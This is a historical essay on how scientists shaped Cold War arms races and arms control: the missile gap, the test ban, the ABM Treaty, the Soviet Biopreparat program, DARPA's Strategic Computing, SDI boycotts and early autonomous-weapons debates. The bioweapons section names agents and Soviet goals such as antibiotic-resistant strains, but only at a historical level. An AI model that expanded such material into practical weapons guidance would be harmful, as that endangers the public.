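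The analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could produce and assumed that the government would use the capacity. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this assumption by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. Spy planes had found few launch sites, but they could not photograph the whole country, so people who believed in the gap could always argue that the missiles were somewhere else. It was impossible to prove that the missiles did not exist, and Groves had set intelligence officers much the same task in 1944. The estimates also reflected the interests of the services that made them. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest numbers, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest.

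John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and sped up missile production early in 1961. The correction that autumn did not reverse the build-up, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, admitted in a 1967 speech that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

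In October 1961 the Pentagon revealed how far ahead the United States was. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union began the build-up that Americans had feared in 1960, and y in Richardson's model started to rise toward the inflated American estimate.

Researchers contributed both to this error and to its correction. The Gaither committee, a panel of civilian experts including scientists, warned Eisenhower in 1957 of a coming Soviet lead and urged more spending on missiles. But Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, and the engineer James Killian had persuaded Eisenhower to build the U-2 spy plane, and they supported the satellites that eventually gave a reliable count of Soviet missiles.

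### Fallout and the test ban

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers had expected a yield of 2 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 14, according to minutes of the General Advisory Committee published by the National Security Archive. The fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Testing had become a health question, and scientists outside the weapons laboratories could collect their own evidence on it. In 1961 Louise Reiss, a physician in St. Louis, reported in *Science* that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, had been increasing in baby teeth.

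In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling took a petition against nuclear testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, to the United Nations. The petition is hard to link to any decision. Eisenhower was already worried about world opinion before it reached the UN, and others were advising him to keep testing. In June 1957 Lawrence and Teller had told him that a few more years of testing would produce bombs with almost no fallout.

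Soviet and Western scientists had meanwhile begun to meet. In July 1957, twenty-two of them gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash for the first of a series of conferences that Rotblat helped to found and then ran. They discussed in private subjects that their governments could hardly discuss at all, and learned who on the other side was competent and who could reach officials. That year Eisenhower also created a science advisory committee in the White House, which gave him a source of advice other than the weapons laboratories. Its members told him in 1958 that a test ban could serve American interests, and he proposed that experts from East and West study how to police one.

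The experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. They agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships, with visits to suspicious sites, could detect explosions in the air down to about one kiloton and most underground explosions above five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and suspend American tests. By November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing, and they did not resume until 1961. The scientists' influence is easier to see here than at any other step toward the treaty, because Eisenhower had made his offer depend on a technical question and the scientists answered it.

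Further research made a complete ban more difficult. Data from American underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a large cavity could muffle a blast. The Americans therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet soil, which Khrushchev regarded as spying. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, Soviet and American scientists suggested sealed automatic earthquake recorders, or "black boxes," to reduce the need for inspections. The Soviet government took up the idea, but by early 1963 the Americans still wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three.

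The treaty signed in Moscow on August 5, 1963, avoided the problem by allowing underground tests. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each state could detect from outside the other's borders. Sakharov wrote that in 1962 he had urged this compromise on the minister in charge of Soviet nuclear weapons. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but the United States conducted more tests after 1963 than before.

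The dates support a sceptical reading. Eisenhower had offered a ban limited to the atmosphere in 1959, and the Americans and British had proposed almost exactly the final terms in August 1962. Khrushchev refused both times, then accepted in July 1963. No scientific discovery in those eleven months explains the change. But during that time the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war, and the Soviet quarrel with China had become open. Both governments had also just completed large series of tests. Most likely, scientists made a limited ban possible, and the leaders' own interests determined when they agreed to it.

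### The case against missile defense

The anti-ballistic missile (ABM) treaty is a harder case for the sceptics, because Soviet officials had to accept the American argument that missile defenses would speed up the arms race. This sounded absurd to them, since shooting down missiles aimed at one's own cities seemed purely defensive. But if one side can stop 100 warheads, the other can add 100 more, or cheap decoys that look like warheads, usually for less than the defense cost. A partial defense also makes a crisis more dangerous by giving each side more reason to strike first. It could not stop a full attack, but it might stop the weakened reply of a country that had already been hit.

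Jack Ruina, a former head of Pentagon research on missile defense, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann put this case to Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964. Few of the Soviet participants agreed. Discussion continued at later meetings and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that the Harvard chemist Paul Doty had organized. The Soviet leadership was still not persuaded in June 1967, when McNamara made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin was indignant and said that defense was moral. The next month Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership in favor of an agreement to limit ABM systems. In 1968 the Soviet government agreed to talks on defensive as well as offensive missiles. The ABM Treaty of May 26, 1972, allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, too few to stop a large attack, and relied mostly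 on satellites for verification.

Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), explains this with the theory of epistemic communities, groups of experts who share both technical knowledge and a view of what policy should follow from it. He argues that American scientists and strategists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960, the Kennedy administration adopted it, and it then spread to the Soviet Union through officials and through meetings such as Pugwash. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) looks more closely at the Soviet side. Scientists there had few routes to power, but the state was so centralized that persuading a handful of leaders could be enough to change policy. American scientists could reach officials and senators far more easily but had to persuade many of them. Some of the evidence about Soviet motives comes from the later recollections of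 people who took part in the meetings, who had an incentive to believe the meetings mattered.

Niall Ferguson (2026) gives a simpler explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. He writes that the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up in strategic forces, which they did at about the time the talks began in 1969. Richard Nixon's government claimed that its ABM program, which survived in the Senate by a single vote that year, had given Moscow a reason to bargain. Both accounts explain the timing well, but they do less to explain why a government that had called defense moral in 1967 accepted strict limits on it while leaving itself room to add offensive weapons. Fear of superior American technology could explain this even if the Soviets had not changed their minds about defense. But Soviet negotiators could act on this fear only after they had accepted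 that an enemy's defenses might be a threat, as Ruina and Gell-Mann had been arguing in 1964.

The idea had less effect on offensive weapons. The United States had justified putting several warheads on each missile as a way to overwhelm Soviet defenses, but it kept deploying these missiles after the treaty limited those defenses to 200 interceptors.

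## 1969–1992: biological weapons and the treaty the Soviet Union broke

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons about six weeks before they signed the ABM Treaty. Biological weapons spread bacteria, viruses or toxins (poisons that living things make) to kill or sicken people, livestock or crops. The United States had renounced its own in 1969. The Soviet Union signed just as it was starting the largest biological weapons program in history. This case supports the hostile-state argument better than any other, because the Soviet Union built the banned weapons in secret.

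### How Nixon came to give the weapons up

The American program dated from 1943. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes it as reaching fruition just when President Nixon ended it. But the public disliked it. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and critics attacked the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In April 1969 Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered one in May. National Security Council staff found that the country had no coherent policy on either kind of weapon.

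Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had opposed biological weapons since 1963, when he spent a summer at the US arms control agency and visited the Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland. An officer there told him that germs were much cheaper than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was a reason not to develop germ weapons, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and would mostly be showing poorer countries a cheap way to threaten American cities.

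Meselson later encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against the weapons. Kissinger, who knew him from Harvard, was looking into the question for Nixon when the two met by chance at an airport, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). Meselson gave him studies of the weapons' risks and limited usefulness. In September 1969 Meselson also circulated a paper on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using gas and germs in war, which the United States had never ratified (Meselson Archive, *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*). Other scientists also had access to Kissinger. That August, Joseph Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, wrote him a letter beginning "Dear Henry" about a meeting of 29 biologists, lawyers and disarmament experts (Slater 1969).

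Many officials already doubted that the weapons were useful. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, so they can't stop an attack. Wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict, and a contagious disease can spread back to the side that released it. Nuclear weapons gave the United States another way to retaliate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep more of the program than Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who wanted to treat chemical and biological weapons separately. That separation let Nixon give up germ weapons and keep nerve gas for retaliation. On November 25, 1969, he renounced all biological weapons, and the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told officials to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological warfare."

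The scientists probably made this decision easier, but it is hard to show that Nixon would have decided otherwise without them. Laird had asked for the review months before Meselson's September paper. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

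The case for Meselson's influence is stronger for toxins. Bacteria make some toxins, but toxins are not alive, and officials disagreed about whether the November decision covered them. In January 1970 Meselson circulated a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?", and in February Nixon renounced toxins as well. Some officials already agreed with Meselson, so Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* is too generous in giving him all the credit, but he made his argument before the government had decided, and it then did what he wanted.

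### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention grew out of a British draft of 1969. The Soviet Union insisted on banning chemical weapons in the same treaty, but dropped that demand in 1971. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. They also give up bombs, sprayers and other equipment for delivering such agents, and promise not to help anyone else get any of these. The treaty took effect in March 1975 and gave members nine months to destroy any weapons they had.

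Under these terms a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. The early steps of both are much the same, and a factory that makes vaccines can switch to weapons. Satellites could count missile launchers for the nuclear treaties, but they could not show what was growing in a tank. Inspectors might have found out more, but the Soviet Union had long resisted having them on its territory. The United States had little reason to insist on inspections, because it was giving up its biological weapons anyway.

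Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet and American negotiators dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The British checks would probably not have exposed a secret factory, though, because they dealt mainly with complaints that a country had used biological weapons. Under the final treaty, a member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

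### Ovchinnikov and the case for a new program

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since 1928, well before the United States. By the late 1960s the program was stagnating. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics, and Soviet biologists were still far behind when Lysenko lost his influence after 1964. Many senior officers thought that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked in the program, claimed that the high command considered ending it. Some Soviet commanders were therefore close to the view of Nixon's advisers, but the scientists with influence over the leadership argued against it.

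The most important figure was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist and one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that in 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov wrote to the party leadership that the country needed to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons. He probably warned that the Pentagon would do so. He reportedly modeled his memorandum on one in which a physicist had urged Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons.

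Ovchinnikov may not have cared much about the weapons. Former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that he wanted political power and money for Soviet biology. He supposedly said that the leadership would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but if it is accurate, he was using the hostile-state argument to raise money.

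His main ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the existing program and had to defend it against officers who wanted to close it. In 1970 a lead article in an American army journal helped Smirnov. It discussed "ethnic weapons," hypothetical agents that would harm some populations more than others. Soviet journals seldom printed articles like this without official approval, so Soviet officers could easily mistake one doctor's speculation for Pentagon policy.

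Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate of the new program. This is strong evidence that a researcher influenced an arms race, in this case by speeding it up, but it is secondhand. Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described the memorandum, had only heard about it from friends, and the Russian archives are closed. Zilinskas dates the secret order founding the new organization, Biopreparat, to 1971, while a later director of Ovchinnikov's institute has said that the first decree came in 1973.

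Meanwhile, Western biologists were debating whether to limit their use of the same techniques. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues worldwide to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, until they understood the hazards. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. The pause held largely because most of the laboratories published their work and depended on a few public funders, who could enforce the rules. Asilomar could not restrain Biopreparat, which did not publish its work or depend on those funders.

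### The belief that the Americans were cheating

The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists in mandatory briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured Fort Detrick, which the Americans were turning into a cancer research center, and complained that the visit was superficial.

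The United States had encouraged this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to send messages claiming that a secret offensive program was continuing. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and that the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The messages therefore overlapped with Ovchinnikov's campaign. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet program, which the Federation of American Scientists summarizes in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think the false belief at least led the Soviets to make more anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

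The deception is unlikely to have caused the whole program. The Soviet Union had been working on the weapons for four decades, and the Central Committee papers that Leitenberg has seen, from 1986 to 1992, never mention the false messages. Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American work, and its chiefs probably had a more accurate picture than the people they briefed. But the messages gave Smirnov's side an answer to anyone who pointed out that the Americans had stopped. After the United States disposed of its weapons, the real y in Richardson's equation was zero, but American agencies were helping to inflate the Soviet estimate of it.

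### What Biopreparat built

Biopreparat looked like a civilian organization for making drugs and vaccines, but it reported to a directorate of the Soviet General Staff. It and laboratories under the ministries of defense, agriculture and health belonged to a system of 40 to 50 facilities. The FAS puts peak employment at 25,000 to 32,000 but gives no source. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin production before a major war, and Leitenberg writes that together they could have made thousands of tons of agents within a year.

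By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 combinations of agent and delivery system. Its agents included anthrax, plague, smallpox and the Marburg virus, as well as diseases of livestock. Biopreparat's scientists also tried to make germs that would resist antibiotics or escape standard diagnostic tests, and to combine genetic material from different viruses. These projects were more ambitious than anything in earlier national programs, but the stockpiles still held conventional strains. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, claimed in *Biohazard* that the country had stored hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. His figures come from memory, and no inspector has been able to check them.

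Soviet delivery systems were less advanced than the biology. The military had spray tanks for medium bombers and bombs that scattered smaller bomblets. Neither could reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviets never completed a system for delivering germs by intercontinental missile. Europe and China were within range, and many of the former weapons scientists named China as the likely target.

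### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. US intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city and that people had breathed them in. In 1980 the US government raised the outbreak with Moscow as possible evidence of a treaty violation.

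Meselson, whom the CIA consulted, thought the Soviet explanation was plausible. Anthrax occurred in animals in the region, and contaminated meat can kill people. He also had reason to be skeptical of American accusations. In 1981 the Reagan administration announced that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were spraying a toxin known as "yellow rain," but he and other scientists concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented their account of Sverdlovsk in the United States, and Meselson again found it believable. But his evidence came from officials of the accused government, and the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

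Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. These showed bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, a sign that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city to find out where the victims had been. The team interviewed survivors and families, mapped the victims' homes and workplaces, and compared the map with old weather records.

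The results appeared in *Science* in November 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from the military laboratory, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on Monday, April 2. Bad meat would not have produced this pattern. The team identified at least 66 deaths and concluded that a cloud of spores had escaped from the laboratory. The American agencies had been right about the cause, and Meselson published the evidence that contradicted his earlier view.

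Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted as Russian president in May 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak. The field study was still worth doing because governments sometimes withdraw admissions. Russia's official position since 1999 has been that the Soviet Union never had an offensive program.

### What each side can take from it

People who favor restraint have to accept that the American example did not persuade the Soviet leadership, and that a treaty without verification let it cheat for nearly two decades. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Pasechnik defected in 1989. American and British officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the program as many as fifteen times, and he repeatedly denied it, though he knew it existed. Yeltsin admitted to the program and in September 1992 promised to let foreign experts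 into the military laboratories, but talks over access had broken down by 1996. The three main military institutes were still closed when Zilinskas and Leitenberg wrote about them.

Under the hostile-state argument, the state that holds back should also suffer for it, but the United States did not. The Soviet Union gained nothing like a decisive strategic advantage, and it dissolved in 1991 without using the weapons against the United States or its allies. It could not use them as a deterrent either, because it had signed the treaty banning them and so had to keep them secret. Zilinskas suggests that their main military value against the United States would have been to kill people who had survived a nuclear war, if the Soviets could deliver them at all. No leader could expect to gain much from that, horrifying as it would have been.

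It is also unclear whether a continued American program would have helped. Many Soviet officials believed the United States still had one, and that belief did not deter them from building their own. If anything, it gave them a reason to build more. The United States needed good intelligence and better defenses for its allies, and it could have had both without making biological weapons.

The United States risked little by giving up biological weapons because its nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack. A state with no other way to retaliate would have taken a much larger risk by stopping. Europeans were more exposed than Americans because the Soviet weapons could reach them. Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack.

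## 1983–1993: Strategic Computing, missile defence and the first refusals by computer scientists

American computer scientists were alarmed by Japan's plan to build "Fifth Generation" computers, which its Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced in the fall of 1981 and began work on in 1982. Programmers would give the machines facts and rules written in formal logic, and many processors working at once would draw conclusions from them. For example, such a machine might diagnose an engine fault from a list of symptoms. *Aim of the Project*, a summary from ICOT, the institute that ran the work, calls this "knowledge information processing." The project's stated purposes were civilian, and Japan was an American ally.

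Some American researchers presented the project as a national emergency. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher whose work the Pentagon had long funded, published a book with Pamela McCorduck in 1983 warning that Japan was about to dominate AI. He told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing." Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote to the presidents of computer companies and lobbied the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research. The worry had some basis because Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, but both men worked in a field that stood to gain from the alarm.

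Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, went to Japan and came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. They still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper said later, and he admitted going to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument. The argument worked so well that a staff member of the House Armed Services Committee scolded him for taking the Japanese too lightly and urged him to spend more than the $50 million he had requested.

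Unlike Compton in 1942, Cooper had looked at the rival program before using it to argue for his own. Kahn had wanted a large increase in computer research for his own reasons, and happened to propose it just as the Japanese announced their plans. His first written proposal, in September 1982, justified the spending by competition with Japan. The May 1983 draft cited competition with the Soviet Union instead, but kept the same three main fields of research. In Richardson's terms, most of the American program came from g, the motives that don't depend on the rival's arms.

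### What DARPA promised and what it got

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan that came out of these drafts, gives an example of why ordinary computers were not good enough. In a recent conflict, a computer-controlled radar was supposed to track approaching aircraft. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent planes in groups of four that split up as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. The fix was simple, but nobody in the field could make it, so programmers at home had to write new software, which was then flown out. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt on the spot.

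Cooper insisted on applications that he could sell to Congress and the armed forces. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the man he asked to help outline them, Clinton Kelly, had previously funded a robot that could do backflips. There was one for each service:

- An autonomous land vehicle for the Army would scout 50 kilometers across country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, dodge obstacles and report what it found.
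- A "pilot's associate" for the Air Force would help with everything from navigation to tactics, fast enough to be useful in combat.
- A battle management system for the Navy would estimate the enemy's strength, propose strikes and simulate the results.

All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply a human expert's rules of thumb. The best ones then had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA estimated that the land vehicle alone would need 6,500 rules and would have to apply 7,000 a second, on a computer small enough to fit on board.

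The plan called for about $600 million over five years, and President Reagan signed the first appropriation in December 1983. Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was ready. Brooks, who had led software development for one of IBM's most important computers, thought the plan favored "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable." The panel reported in December 1984, when the program was already under way.

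By 1993 DARPA had spent an extra $1 billion and did not have the thinking machines it had promised. It had planned to develop chips, computers and AI software together and join them into working systems, but Roland and Shiman conclude that "the connection failed." Neither the land vehicle nor the pilot's associate succeeded as an integrated system. The program did help advance computers with many processors, and its managers continued this stronger part under the name "high performance computing."

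Japan spent less than the United States, although the two totals cover different things. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at 54 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Kahn had warned in 1982 that Japan planned to outspend the United States five to one on basic AI technology. The Japanese engineers built prototype machines for logical inference and the programming languages to run them. Bibel, an outside evaluator, was impressed by the gains from parallel processing and by the use of logic to design hardware and software together (*Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, 1992). But the project was a commercial failure, according to Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025), and Cooper and Kahn had judged it correctly in private.

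### The computer scientists who objected

In October 1981 a group at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California, began an electronic discussion about computers and nuclear war. The group became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) and incorporated in March 1983. Two weeks later, on March 23, Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars," was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space.

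One of CPSR's two arguments against Strategic Computing was that the military applications would steer all the research supporting them, so that even a chip designer would be helping to build "killer robots." CPSR warned that a scout vehicle could easily become a robot tank, and that its programmers would have to write rules for telling an enemy from a child. CPSR overstated its case about the research, because faster parallel computers have many uses besides robot tanks. But how a machine would tell an enemy from a child is a good question, and campaigners against autonomous weapons raised it again decades later.

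The other argument, made by Severo Ornstein and Terry Winograd, two of CPSR's leading members, was that computers were too unpredictable to control nuclear weapons. Nobody knew how to write an error-free program complex enough to run a missile defense, and an error might start a nuclear war. They had reason to worry, because DARPA's plan cited missile defense as a case where "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely. When two senators asked Cooper whether the president would have time to decide anything before such a system fired, he called the question hypothetical and lost his temper.

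CPSR had little visible effect on Strategic Computing. Most computer scientists doubted DARPA's claims but welcomed its money, which was added to the existing budget rather than taken from other projects. DARPA was also the largest funder of their field. According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR's opposition raised the program's standing in the Pentagon, where officers liked the idea of fighting robots.

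### Parnas and the software that nobody could test

David Parnas was harder to dismiss as an opponent of military work. He had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In May 1985 the SDI office asked him to join a panel on computing for missile defense, at $1,000 a day. He resigned on June 28. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* called him the first scientist hired by the office who was known to have quit.

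*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) starts from the difference between software and other engineering. A small change in the load on a bridge or an amplifier normally has a small effect, so engineers can test a few cases and calculate the rest. Software lacks this continuity, so a hypothetical program that correctly tracks 255 missiles may crash at 256. Software also has too many possible states to test them all. Programmers make it reliable by using it and fixing it when it fails. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

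Nobody could test a missile defence under realistic conditions, because that would take a full nuclear attack. Its programmers could not know in advance what the Soviet warheads and decoys would look like, or which of its own sensors and computers would survive the opening minutes. The battle might last about an hour, which is too short to find and fix a mistake. The system would also be the largest software project ever attempted. Parnas did not expect AI to solve the problem, and he thought mathematical proofs of correctness were far from able to handle even small software systems. He concluded that even if the software worked, no one could have good reason to trust it.

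The SDI office's own experts disagreed with Parnas. The Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) concluded that the necessary computing and software were within reach. But even if engineers could write the software, Parnas could still be right that they could never be sure it would work. That uncertainty matters most for Reagan's original goal of shielding cities, which requires a defense that works nearly perfectly the first time. Parnas's case is much weaker against a defense meant only to make a Soviet attack less certain of success, since it could tolerate some bugs. However, a partial defense brings back the first-strike danger that motivated the ABM Treaty.

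His objections reached officials. The Ronald Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985), a folder from the files of a National Security Council official, lists his letter and essays, and he testified to a congressional committee that December. Neither shows that officials were persuaded, and the SDI office continued work on the software.

### Seven thousand refusals

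In June 1985, the same month that Parnas resigned, two physicists at Cornell, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, began circulating a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. They joined forces with scientists at the University of Illinois who had a similar petition. By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today. The signers included 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. In the end, nearly 7,000 people signed. In Britain, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments that organizers reached signed a similar pledge.

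Eight computer scientists at Berkeley, including Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, signed the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, which called the program "technically dubious and politically unwise."

The signers wanted to withhold their endorsement from SDI and did not expect to leave its office short of staff. They argued in the national pledge, which the American Physical Society has reprinted, that a researcher who took the money would lend a university's name to the program just when the government wanted famous institutions to help win over Congress. This approach was sensible because many of the signers, such as the particle theorist Steven Weinberg, were never likely to design space weapons anyway.

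The people with the relevant skills were less united. In Cornell's electrical engineering department, between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty showed some interest in SDI contracts, and those most likely to take part worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. An SDI recruiting drive in the spring of 1985 had drawn about 3,000 inquiries from scientists. Some who shared the signers' doubts disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, who had argued against missile defense to Soviet scientists in 1964, urged "extreme caution" about pressing colleagues to join.

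### The physicists' study and the retreat

In November 1983 the council of the American Physical Society approved a study of directed-energy weapons, lasers and particle beams that would travel at or near the speed of light to destroy missiles. The Pentagon's research chief endorsed the idea, and the council hoped the study group would see secret data. The report came out on April 23, 1987. According to The Scientist's *APS*, its main finding was that the technology needed to improve by factors of 100 to more than a million before the weapons would perform acceptably. Even in the best case, according to the summary quoted in Physics Today (1987), it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" just to know whether they could work.

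Supporters of SDI attacked the time estimate more than the physics. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* conceded that the group had described the scientific problems respectably but said it had not justified its ten-year estimate. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, answered with a 70-page paper. The physicists' report covered only beam weapons, so it could not settle whether rockets might intercept missiles.

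Congress was already cutting the administration's requests by then. In 1985 the administration had proposed spending $26 billion over five years. The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* reported that Congress gave the program $3.5 billion for fiscal year 1987, 27 percent less than the $4.8 billion requested. It predicted that Congress would grant at most $3.9 billion for 1988, about 28 percent less than the $5.4 billion requested. Fiscal year 1987 began in October 1986, more than six months before the physicists reported, so their study can't explain the first cut, and the expected second cut was only slightly deeper.

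The pledge and Parnas's testimony came early enough to matter. The Scientist lists SDI's declining technical credibility among Congress's reasons for cutting the program, along with reluctance to pay so much and anger that the administration was reinterpreting the ABM Treaty to allow more testing. Members who thought SDI too expensive would probably have cut it anyway, but doing so was easier when most of the leading physicists said it wouldn't work. Even after the cuts, SDI had far more money than at the start, when the administration gathered $1.6 billion of existing missile defense research and added $400 million.

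In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush narrowed the program's goal to stopping a limited number of missiles, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the office and gave priority to defenses against shorter-range missiles. The end of the Cold War explains these changes better than the scientists' criticism does, because the massive Soviet attack that Reagan had wanted to stop no longer seemed likely. But the technical criticism had also made a complete shield hard to justify as a goal. The end of the Cold War cannot explain the cuts of 1986 and 1987, when the Soviet Union still looked permanent.

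The refusals hurt SDI's prestige somewhat and probably lost it some money in Congress, but the work went to people who were willing to do it. The SDI office could hire from weapons laboratories and aerospace companies, and in 1986 both supporters and opponents of SDI told the Los Angeles Times that the pledge was unlikely to cripple the program. Science for the People (1988), a magazine of the scientific left, overstated the effect of the refusals when it ran an article under the line "How scientists are stopping" SDI.

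## 2009–2020: the campaign against autonomous weapons and the protest at Google

CPSR had asked in the 1980s how a robot tank would tell an enemy from a child. The question became more practical after 2001, when the United States began to fire missiles from drones. Pilots still flew the drones by remote control, but engineers could see how software might take over the pilot's job, including the decision to fire. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) to press for limits before armies had weapons that could decide to fire on their own.

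In November 2012 the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, which said that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A new weapon that would select human targets on its own needed approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive did not ban such weapons, and an officer could arguably exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release one, without seeing each target. Critics wanted "meaningful human control" over attacks, which sounds stricter but also has no agreed definition.

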